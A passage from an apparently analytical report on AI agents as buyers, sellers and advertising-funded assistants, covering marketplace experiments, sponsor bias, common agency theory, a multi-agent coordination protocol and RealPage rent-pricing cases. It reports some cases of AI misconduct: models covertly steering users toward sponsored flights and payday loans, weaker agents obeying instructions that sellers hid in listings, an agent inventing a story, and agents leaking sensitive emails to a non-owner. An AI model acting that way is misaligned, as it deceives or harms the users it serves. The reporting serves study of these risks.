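The 2.07 extra deals therefore matter more for the economy than the price differences do, but they are harder to interpret. The estimate compares how the same person did with Opus in one mixed market and with Haiku in the other. In both markets, Opus and Haiku agents competed for the same items, and each item could be sold only once. Suppose a Haiku agent's owner would pay up to $60 for the bicycle, but an Opus agent buys it first for an owner who would pay up to $70. Opus closes one more deal and Haiku one fewer, but the total surplus is only $10 higher than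 if the Haiku agent had bought the bicycle. If the two owners' valuations were reversed, the surplus would be $10 lower. A test of whether stronger agents create more value would have to compare the total surplus in the all-Opus markets with that in the mixed ones. Since there were two of each, the difference would have to be large to mean much.

A completed deal can destroy value if the agent misjudges what its owner wants. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. If the second snowboard was worth $10 to him and $20 to the seller, the surplus was −$10, whatever price the agents agreed on.

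The price estimates also suggest that each side could have a reason to use Opus even though both would be worse off if both did. Suppose Opus costs $1 more per deal than Haiku, the number of deals stays the same, and the $2.68 and $2.45 effects are additive when both sides use Opus. The table shows how each side fares compared with a deal between two Haiku agents.

| Who uses Opus | Seller | Buyer | Together |
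|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Seller only | +$1.68 | −$2.68 | −$1.00 |
| Buyer only | −$2.45 | +$1.45 | −$1.00 |
| Both | −$0.77 | −$1.23 | −$2.00 |

Each side does better by paying for Opus, whatever the other side does. But if both pay, the price moves by only 23 cents and both end up worse off than if they had used cheaper agents, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The extra money they spend goes to the company that sells the models. The dilemma would disappear if stronger agents found enough good trades that weaker ones would miss, but the experiment leaves open whether they do.

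### Whether the losing side noticed

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with the Opus agents' deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Twenty-eight people had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other. When they ranked everything their agents had bought and sold, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. But the result would have been significant by the usual test only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus, so the comparison could have missed a moderate tendency to notice the difference. Anthropic calls the inequality imperceptible to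 the participants, which is a little stronger than this evidence supports.

People are unlikely to notice. The buyer who pays $65 for the bicycle still gains $5, so the deal looks fine to him. He would have to know that another model could have obtained a lower price, and in an ordinary market he has no parallel run for comparison.

It is hard to say how far these results apply elsewhere. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models and also analysed the data. They traded with colleagues, using the company's money. All the agents came from one family of models, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. A business selling to strangers would have more reason to exploit a weak agent. On the other hand, many shops have fixed prices, which leave a capable agent nothing to negotiate.

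### How Magentic Marketplace works

Bansal and colleagues invented the customers in their study to make it easier to measure how well customers do in such a market. They also created two sets of businesses, Mexican restaurants and contractors, and tested each at two sizes, the larger with 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant agent acted for each customer and a service agent for each business.

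One invented customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant searches and gets a list of names and descriptions, but it has to message the restaurants to learn prices and other details. A restaurant's agent can reply and send a proposal with items and a price, which the assistant can accept by paying. Restaurants' agents cannot contact customers first.

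The customer's utility from a purchase is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value to her of having her need met, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything she asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the requested items. If a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, *V* is $22. A suitable restaurant that charges $10 gives her a utility of 22 − 10 = $12. A $9 plate at a restaurant without live music gives her −$9, because the meal counts for nothing and she has still paid. Consumer welfare is the sum over all completed purchases.

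This measure covers only customers. If a suitable restaurant cuts its price from $11 to $9, consumer welfare rises by $2, but the restaurant receives $2 less, so the total surplus is unchanged. A bad match costs the customer the full $22, so large changes in consumer welfare probably come mostly from bad matches or purchases that never happened.

The team compared the agents with simple rules for choosing among restaurants that serve the right dishes. One rule picks at random, another takes the cheapest, and a third picks at random among those that also have the right amenities. The optimum is the cheapest restaurant that meets every requirement.

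When assistants had to write their own search queries and page through the results, the proprietary models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better than picking at random or taking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, but not better than the rule that knew the amenities. When the system gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. Agents were therefore fairly good at questioning restaurants and comparing answers, and most of their welfare loss came from failing to find the right restaurants to ask. The open model Qwen3-14B did badly even with perfect search. It sometimes stopped before paying or bought from several businesses without a basis for choosing them.

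Some businesses also tried to deceive the assistants with false claims about themselves or their competitors, or with text disguised as instructions. The stronger models mostly resisted, but several weaker ones did not, and some sent all their payments to the dishonest business.

### More options and faster offers

Showing the assistants more restaurants made them choose worse. When the search returned 100 results instead of 3, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt it. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however long the list was, so a longer list gave them more chances to pick unsuitable ones, which an ideal shopper would ignore. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every restaurant it saw, but this didn't improve its results.

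Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants' habit of accepting early offers is part of the cause. Across models, assistants took the first proposal 60–100% of the time and rarely took the third. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for whoever answers first, but GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

Taking the first offer costs nothing and may be sensible if the offers are identical, but it becomes expensive when they differ. Suppose three suitable restaurants set their prices independently, each equally likely to be anywhere between $8 and $14. On average, the first to answer charges $11 and the cheapest charges $9.50, so an assistant that doesn't wait loses an average of $1.50 per meal.

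The effect on sellers could be worse. Cutting prices gains a restaurant few customers if their assistants have already paid someone else, but replying a second sooner may gain it most of them. Businesses would then spend money on faster replies instead of better food or lower prices.

### What newer models do

Every model that Magentic Marketplace tested now has stronger successors, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. Other experiments have looked at parts of the problem.

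*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and showed each choice in both orders. Five small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, picked the first hotel 88–100% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, although two hardly responded to price. The bias towards the top of a list therefore seems weaker in more capable models. This is only weak evidence about the bias towards early offers, because the models saw all the hotels at once.

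The models that did compare hotels had different preferences. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even within the GPT-5.4 family, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for one more point of review score, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 and GPT-5.4 Nano $500. (These estimates assume a room at $250 a night, and they change with the format of the prompt.) A user who switches to a cheaper model may therefore get an agent with different preferences as well as less skill. The users in this test had stated no preference, so none of the models' preferences is wrong in itself.

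Newer and stronger models can also bargain so hard that trades fail. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade one unit each per round in a double auction, the system that stock exchanges use. Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when someone accepts the best price on the other side. Each trader knows only its own price limit. The limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps on both sides.

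Surplus is highest when the six buyers willing to pay the most are paired with the six sellers willing to accept the least. The gaps between their limits are $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and zero, so the available surplus is $7.50.

| Model for all 22 traders | Surplus realised, round 1 | Surplus realised, round 5 | Lowest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 58% |
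| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 79% |

GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved their offers by one cent at a time and waited for the gap between the two sides to close. Closing a 50-cent gap this way takes about 50 improvements, but all 22 traders shared only 300 turns per round. In the worst round the agents made an average of 2.2 trades and realised $2.70 of the $7.50. Longer rounds would probably have raised that amount. Struski and colleagues also warn against concluding that smaller models trade better in general, because the experiment was not designed to test model size.

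This is consistent with the result in Anthropic's office, where the stronger model closed more deals. Opus had that advantage in markets where many of the other agents were weaker, while GPT-5.4 was trading with copies of itself. An agent that concedes little may do well against one that concedes easily, but fail to reach deals with another like itself. The all-Opus markets did not have this problem, so it does not affect every strong model.

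The same trade-off appears between two agents. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro took 72.6% of the surplus as a seller but closed only 91.7% of its deals, the lowest rate of any seller. If the deals it failed to close were as valuable as the ones it closed, its owner received about 67% of the available surplus, the buyers received 25%, and 8% was lost. OpenAI's o3 closed 95.6% of its deals as a seller. If Gemini had closed deals at that rate, its owner could have earned the same amount with a share of just under 70%, and the buyers would have earned more.

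### Transaction costs

Transaction costs are the costs of making a trade apart from the price, such as those of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side delivers. Coase used them to explain why firms exist, and they also explain why many worthwhile trades never happen.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two people whose assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One assistant gives way in return for a payment from the other. Suppose Ben has the room and values it $15 above his second choice, while Ana values it $40 above hers. If she pays him $25 to give it up, she gains $15 and he gains $10, a total surplus of $25. People almost never make such a trade. If finding each other and haggling takes $15 worth of time from each of them, the $30 total exceeds the surplus. If two agents can do it for 50 cents each,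 $24 of the surplus is left.

This is the best reason to hope that agents will create value and not just redistribute it. The market in Anthropic's office partly fits this pattern, because few people would take the time to negotiate over 19 ping-pong balls themselves. When asked, 46% of participants told Anthropic they would pay for such a service.

Agents reduce some transaction costs much more than others. They make searching and haggling easy, but they cannot easily tell whether a bicycle works or a seller will turn up. These problems hardly arose in the office market, since buyers and sellers were colleagues who met in person. Agents also create new work, because an owner has to check the agent's judgement as well as the goods. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent in the office market invented a harmless story about moving into a new flat, but an invented detail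 about a used car would do harm.

### The operator as a further party

The interaction effect between two agents in a market depends partly on the market's operator, because the operator decides who can see which offers and in what order, who may speak first, and when trading stops. Economists call the study of such rules market design.

The operator of a market can have a large effect on consumer welfare through the number of search results it returns. According to Microsoft, consumer welfare with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 to 600 when the search returned 100 results instead of 3. The customers, restaurants and models were the same, so this setting alone accounted for the drop of 1,200, or 12 for each of the 100 customers. By the counterfactual test, the operator is a cause of every bad purchase that a shorter list would have prevented, even if it favours neither side and earns nothing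 from the sale. An operator that takes money from sellers also has a financial reason to care about the order of the list.

The operator could also correct some of the agents' weaknesses. It could hold all the restaurants' proposals until a deadline and show them in random order, so that a faster reply brought no advantage, though customers would wait a little longer. In the double auction, it could require each new offer to improve on the last by at least five cents, so that a 50-cent gap closed in at most 10 steps instead of 50. Neither experiment tried these changes, and agents might respond to them in unexpected ways.

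Who makes the first offer matters even between two agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a theoretical benchmark in which a buyer in a supply chain has information the seller lacks. If the buyer proposes first, its offer reveals that information, whereas a seller who proposes first has to choose between an offer that suits either type of buyer and one that separates the two types.

Auction rules affect both who wins and how truthfully agents bid. Suppose two agents bid for the last table at a restaurant, which is worth $100 to the first agent's owner and $80 to the second's. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so neither agent gains by bidding less than its owner's true value, and the first owner gets the table for $80. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so both agents bid below their owners' true values. If the first agent bids $60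 and the second bids $65, the table goes to the owner who values it less, and $20 of value is lost. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) finds that such losses in simulated agent markets are often much smaller than the theoretical worst case, and concludes that the simpler first-price auction is usually good enough.

Rules can even determine who counts as a party. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated copying agents' route-planning skill and had the copies do the same tasks under different rules. Under one set, the copy was a new supplier and received the payment. Under another, the original's owner licensed the copy and received the payment. Under a third, the copy was a successor that shared the original's duties. The technical record was identical under each set of rules, which illustrates that logs of what agents did may not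 be enough to settle who should be paid. Every task succeeded, so the simulation provides no evidence on which arrangement works best.

Rules meant to protect customers do not always create value either. A rule that makes restaurants describe themselves accurately adds surplus by preventing bad matches. A price cap mostly moves money from sellers to buyers, and it destroys surplus if some sellers leave. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) found that, with scripted sellers, protective rules raised welfare only when the sellers had a specific way of destroying it. Otherwise the rules might only redistribute welfare or reduce it. An apparently strong benefit from such rules also depended largely on the software around the language models, which is a reason for caution about any single simulated market, including Magentic Marketplace.

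### Cheaper trade and unequal agents

Tomašev and colleagues worry that unequal agents could widen the gap between rich and poor. Agents can negotiate far more often than people, so a small advantage per deal adds up. Someone whose agent makes 500 purchases a year and loses $2.45 on each would lose about $1,200, without any single deal looking unfair. This assumes that every purchase involves haggling, which is far from true today. But easier negotiation may encourage more sellers to abandon fixed prices. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to push agents towards ever faster bargaining, and compare this to high-speed share trading, where automated systems are thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010.

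The evidence is stronger for the worry than for the hope, at least at the scale of single deals. When models were randomly assigned, people represented by the better model got better prices. No experiment has yet measured how much surplus people gain from trades they would not have made without agents, and that gain could be much larger than the amounts the agents bargain over. If a trade between Ana's and Ben's agents creates $24 of surplus, whether Ana gets $14 or $10 of it matters less than whether the trade happens.

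Researchers could learn more by changing some agents while leaving the rest of a market alone. *BazaarBench* (2026) does this by simulating 100 agents trading second-hand goods for 30 days and then running 20 of them on a different model while the other 80 keep the original. If the 20 gain exactly what the 80 lose, the new model has only changed how the gains from trade are divided.

A market's operator could also remove the inequality by supplying the same model to everyone, as Anthropic did in its all-Opus markets. But buyers and sellers would then have to trust one company to run the market and represent both sides.

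## One assistant serving users, developers and advertisers

A company that runs an ad-funded assistant also has to serve both sides of a sale with a single agent. The user wants the best product, each seller wants the assistant to recommend its own, and the company wants revenue. Economists call this common agency, and their main result about it describes when the shared agent will make the choice with the greatest total benefit for everyone involved. Whether the result applies to a real assistant depends on what the advertisers' money can change.

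### How ChatGPT selects and sells adverts

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists launches in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. Adults on the free plan and subscribers to the Go plan may see adverts. Go costs $8 a month in the US, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). More expensive plans have no adverts, and free users can switch them off if they accept fewer messages.

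The adverts appear below an answer and are labelled as sponsored. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, they run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its answers. By default, the model has no access to the advert below its answer. OpenAI keeps adverts out of conversations about health or politics, and it gives advertisers only totals, such as how many people clicked.

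The advertising system matches adverts to the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, to past chats and earlier reactions to adverts. Advertisers can submit "context hints" that describe suitable conversations. At first they paid per view, and in May 2026 OpenAI added the option to bid per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). In *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a page for advertisers, OpenAI suggests a starting maximum bid of $3–5 a click.

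One version of that page describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Another version omits the sentence, so OpenAI may have changed the method or only its description. In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead. Suppose a hotel bids $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.4, and a hostel bids $4 with a score of 0.6. Their weighted bids are 2.0 and 2.4, so the hostel wins and pays 2.0 / 0.6, or about $3.33 a click. The weighting lets the user's interests affect the result somewhat, although the operator estimates those interests.

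The auction decides which advert fills the space under the answer. If the separation works as OpenAI describes, no advertiser can buy a recommendation in the answer. The evidence for this separation is mostly OpenAI's own statements. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, know of only one audit of adverts in deployed chatbots, which confirmed that ChatGPT places them below the answer. An audit of placement cannot show whether the answer would have been different without advertising.

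Other companies have published different policies on adverts, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares. Microsoft's Copilot also puts adverts below the answer, but introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation. Google can place them above, below or, in some countries, inside the AI-written summaries in its search results. Anthropic says that conversations with Claude will carry no adverts or unsolicited product placements.

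### Whether models favour a sponsor

Separation matters because models often favour a sponsor when an operator mixes advertising into their instructions. Addison Wu and colleagues tested 23 models, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two old OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

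Each model played a booking assistant whose system prompt (standing instructions that an operator writes and the user doesn't see) mentioned a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could choose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200–1,500 and another at $500–700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4 Mini to 81% for Qwen3.5 9B. The OpenAI models averaged 53%. When the user named the cheaper airline and asked to book it, the open models still brought up the sponsored flight 42% of the time, and in about 72% of those cases they didn't make the sponsorship clear.

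In a harsher test, the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The open models mentioned such a loan or lender in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts include replies that advised against the loan. Maier and colleagues estimated the resulting overcount at below 2%, but they read only 30 replies, which is too few to establish that figure. When GPT-4o was told to promote study services, it did so in only 4% of its answers to maths questions.

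Users could largely avoid sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. This cut the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1%, and the OpenAI models' rate to zero. But users who don't suspect bias have no reason to ask for a table. The measured rates are also sensitive to how the answers are judged. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the sponsored rate came out at 4.7% because the model judging the answers often ran out of tokens before giving a verdict.

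The users in those experiments were simulated. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a real catalogue. They secretly chose a random fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

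| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, first in the list, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Position made little difference, but persuasion by the model made a large one, which is a good reason to keep sponsors out of the text of an answer. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels could easily be due to chance.

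It is less clear that the persuaded readers lost anything. Afterwards, everyone could swap their book for $1, and 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and about 1 point in the search group. The books were free and the sponsored ones were no worse than the rest, whereas a traveller who ends up with a $1,350 flight instead of a similar one at $600 loses $750.

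### Common agency: paying for the choice

In 1986 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed what happens when several principals each offer a reward that depends on one agent's choice. Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two products to buy and will follow its recommendation. After subtracting the price, product A is worth 10 to her and product B is worth 6. A sale is worth 3 to A's seller and 6 to B's seller, so the total value is 13 for A and 12 for B. The assistant's operator has no preference of its own and recommends whichever product brings it more money.

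If only the sellers can pay, A's seller will offer up to 3. B's seller can offer slightly more, so the assistant recommends B.

If the user can also pay according to the choice, she would pay up to 4 to get A, because it is worth 4 more to her than B. A's seller would pay up to 3, so the offers for A can total up to 7, while those for B can total at most 6. A wins once the offers for it reach 6. The user may pay anything from 3 to 4 of that, and A's seller pays the rest. The table assumes that she pays 3.5 and the seller pays 2.5.

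| Who influences the choice | Product | User | A's seller | B's seller | Operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers pay the operator | B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Sellers and user pay the operator | A | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Nobody pays, assistant picks the user's favourite | A | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Sellers cut their prices instead | A | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The user's payment leads to the better product, but the operator gets most of the benefit. Its revenue doubles from 3 to 6, while the user gains 0.5. She does far better if the sellers have to compete for her by cutting prices. B's seller could give up its whole 6, which would make B worth 12 to her, so A's seller has to cut its price by 2 to match.

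However, an assistant that considers only the user doesn't always maximise the total. If a sale of B were worth 8 to its seller, B would have the higher total, 14 against 13, but the assistant would still recommend A unless B's seller lowered its price.

### When the shared agent chooses well

Bernheim and Whinston's efficiency result has demanding conditions. Everyone whose gains and losses count must be able to see which option the agent chose and make a binding offer that depends on that choice. They must know what each option is worth to every party, and be able to pay in money that all of them value equally. Their offers must also be what Bernheim and Whinston call truthful. Each party settles on a gain to keep, then offers whatever each option is worth to it beyond that gain, or nothing if the option is worth less. In the example, the user keeps 6.5, so she offers 3.5 for A and nothing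 for B.

Truthful offers matter when there are three or more options. Two parties might both gain from the best option but offer nothing for it, because neither could afford to win it alone and each expects the other to offer nothing.

Users of a real assistant don't meet these conditions. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays to avoid adverts, but pays the same whichever product ChatGPT recommends. Someone who asks an assistant for advice usually doesn't know that A is worth 10 to her. She also can't see the system prompt. Bernheim and Whinston showed in a companion paper that when the agent's actions are hidden, the outcome is efficient only in special cases.

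The operator's concern for its reputation could replace the user's payment. Suppose it expects to lose *w* dollars of future business for every dollar by which its recommendation is worse for the user. Recommending B then costs it 4*w*, so it prefers A if

3 > 6 − 4*w*,

that is, if *w* is above 0.75. Reputation is unlikely to have so strong an effect when users don't notice the steering. In the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people whom the model openly tried to persuade reported any bias.

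### Can an assistant be loyal to its user?

Parties besides advertisers also influence an assistant. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe four parties that shape what an agent does: the model's trainer, the host that runs the model, the developer of the software around it, and the user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for parties whose goals an agent may serve without the user's knowledge.

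The flight experiment shows this joint influence. With the same sponsorship instructions, the sponsored rate ranged from 17% to 81% across models, and the average fell to 1% when the user asked for a table. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes more generally that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without specifying for whom. A system can pursue a well-defined goal transparently and still serve one group at the expense of another.

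US agency law expects a human agent to act solely for the principal. *Agents Aren't Agents*, apparently an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, calls undivided loyalty impossible for an AI agent unless someone overrides its safeguards, which would leave an agent that helps its user commit crimes. This argument combines safeguards with the influence of sponsors, and the two are better treated separately. A lawyer who refuses to forge a document is still loyal to her client, because the law requires agents to follow only lawful instructions, but she is disloyal if she takes a secret commission from the other side. Similarly, safeguards limit what an assistant will do for the user, whereas a sponsor changes which lawful options it recommends. An operator can refuse the sponsor's money even though it can't responsibly remove the safeguards.

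Model developers have tried to manage competing instructions by ranking them. They train a model to put the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text from web pages or tool results. This helps against a seller who hides commands in a product description, but not when the operator's own system prompt favours a sponsor. Maier and colleagues think the sponsorship cue works because that prompt ranks so high. The table request may have succeeded because it didn't contradict the operator. A ranking could also reserve some matters for the user, such as an honest answer about who is paying, but models don't follow rankings reliably. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data after someone other than their owner called the request urgent.

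Disclosure seems a simpler remedy and has some legal support, since a human agent may serve several principals if all of them give informed consent, but it did little to change choices in the book experiment. Disclosure is also unreliable when adverts reach an assistant through its tools, for example when it queries a shopping service whose operator puts paid items in the results. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 0.57% showed signs of advertising, but of the 6,499 adverts they collected, just 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination.

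In experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues summarise, a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to pick an item, though the effect was weaker when the agents' instructions said they were acting for a booking platform. The user sees the label only if the model repeats it. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that every paid result carry separate data fields for the advertiser, the reason the result was selected and the link's destination. The user's software could then display these fields regardless of what the model writes.

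A stronger remedy would make the operator a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first. Legal scholars have proposed this for technology companies since 2015. Cheong and colleagues attribute the lack of progress partly to platforms serving many users with conflicting interests and rarely acting for any one of them. An agent that books a flight for one person fits the idea much better. The duty would have to fall on a company, because software has no assets or reputation to lose. In the worked example, the duty would require the operator to recommend A, which gives the user 10 and the operator nothing. The assistant would then need another source of funding, since OpenAI says it carries adverts to fund free and cheap access.

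### Several principals who each bring an agent

Principals can also conflict when each has an agent of their own. Suppose Alice and Bob are engineers whose coding agents can edit the same program, and neither engineer can give orders to the other's agent. Unlike the buyers and sellers in Anthropic's office market, they can't simply decline to deal with each other, because they share the files. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol, a set of rules for messages between agents, for cases with no common superior. In its stricter form it works like this:

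1. Each agent registers with a coordinator, a program that all the parties use, and identifies its principal.
2. Before changing anything, an agent announces its goal and the files or other items it plans to touch.
3. The coordinator compares the announcements. If two overlap, it sends both agents a conflict report.
4. The agents accept or dispute the report and give their reasons. If they can't agree, either can escalate the conflict to an arbiter, who may be a person.
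5. If nobody resolves the conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed items and rejects any changes to them.
6. Each completed change includes digital fingerprints of the files before and after. The coordinator rejects a change based on an outdated version.

The coordinator also records which principal was responsible for each announcement, change and decision, and what the agent knew at the time. This lets the parties check afterwards who did what, which the retailer investigating its supplier's agent could not do.

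Qian and colleagues ran seven demonstrations, most of them with agents running on Claude. In one, Alice's agent planned to fix a security fault and Bob's planned to remove duplicated code, and both plans involved the same two files. When asked separately, both agents said the security fix should go first. Bob's agent then submitted a change based on the old files. The coordinator rejected it, and Bob's agent redid the work on the new version. In another demonstration, the agents of a family planning a trip disagreed over whether to camp or stay in a guesthouse on the second day. They agreed on the guesthouse for that night and camping for the next. In a further demonstration, two agents continued to disagree, so a third Claude agent decided as arbiter.

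These runs show that the messages work, but they provide little evidence about principals with strongly opposed interests. The speed test is also weak. Three agents reviewed connected parts of a program in 27 seconds with the protocol, compared with 132 seconds without it. But the slower agents worked one after another with a person mediating, while the faster ones worked in parallel. Total time spent on model calls was similar, at 63 seconds for the slower agents and 57 for the faster ones. Split equally among three agents working in parallel, 57 seconds of calls would take only 19 seconds, so much of the gain probably came from working in parallel. A better test would include parallel agents without the protocol and be run more than once. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they ran theirs only once.

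The protocol also needs an honest coordinator, and it only partly protects against participants who lie. Two colleagues can easily agree on who runs the coordinator, but rival companies may not. The coordinator detects only overlaps between the items that agents declare, so it could miss a change to one file that breaks another.

MPAC makes a conflict visible because each side's position comes from a separate agent. When an assistant has a sponsor in its system prompt, the same conflict takes place inside one model, and the user sees only the recommendation. MPAC can't correct this. If Alice's agent insists on a paid software library because the agent's developer earns a commission, the coordinator will record that as Alice's position.

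## Rival companies' pricing software and higher prices

When competing firms buy pricing software from the same supplier, that supplier serves several principals, as an ad-funded assistant does, but these principals largely want the same thing. For example, every landlord benefits if the building next door charges more, and tenants pay the higher rents without having had a say in the choice of software. Prices can also rise when each firm runs its own program and the programs only react to one another. Most court cases concern shared suppliers, and most experiments study separate programs.

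### The RealPage cases

The Texas company RealPage sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations. The US Justice Department alleged that the software set rents using confidential information that competing landlords had supplied. It also alleged that some features limited rent cuts and kept competitors' rents aligned, and that rival property managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham metropolitan areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

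The main cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The federal government and RealPage settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Associated Press, *New limits for a rent algorithm*, 2025).

Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. The settlements created a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented in buildings licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny the allegations, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The court has since approved the settlements, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 described in Strupp's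 (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, separately settled with several states for $7 million. North Carolina's own case was still open when the judge approved the federal settlement.

The federal settlement bars RealPage from using competitors' non-public data when it generates recommendations, but RealPage may still train its models on such data once they are at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* called the deal a "green light" for algorithmic price-fixing. RealPage says its software helps landlords make informed, independent decisions.

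### How shared data can raise rents

A shared supplier can link competitors who never speak to each other:

1. Each landlord sends the supplier its signed rents and vacancies.
2. The supplier's software combines these figures and estimates how tenants respond to rent changes.
3. The software recommends a rent to each landlord.
4. If most landlords follow the recommendations, their rents move together.

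Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. It can raise rents even if nobody designs it to. Suppose a landlord with 100 flats considers raising rents by 5%. If it acts alone, ten tenants move to buildings nearby, and its income falls to 90 × 1.05 = 94.5% of what it was. If every landlord nearby also raises rents by 5%, only two tenants leave, and its income rises to 98 × 1.05 = 102.9%. Software that learned from periods when its customers raised rents together would predict that increases raise income, and would recommend one to each customer.

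Shared data can also expose secret discounts. A landlord with empty flats might advertise them at $2,000 a month but give new tenants one month free, which lowers the real rent over a year to $1,833 a month. Competitors see only the advertised rent, so they have no reason to respond. If the signed leases go to a supplier the competitors also use, its software can respond for them within days, and the discount wins fewer tenants. This helps explain the settlement's 12-month rule, because year-old leases reveal little about who is discounting now.

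### When undercutting doesn't pay

Separate pricing programs share no data, but each can track the other's public prices. Economists model this as a repeated game. Suppose two firms sell similar products and each earns 10 per period if both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 for one period, but its rival then cuts its price too, and both earn 6 in every later period.

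Let *d* be how much a firm values the next period's profit relative to this period's. It is below 1 because money now is worth more than money later, and because the market might not last. The two choices are worth

keeping the price high: 10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + … = 10 / (1 − *d*)

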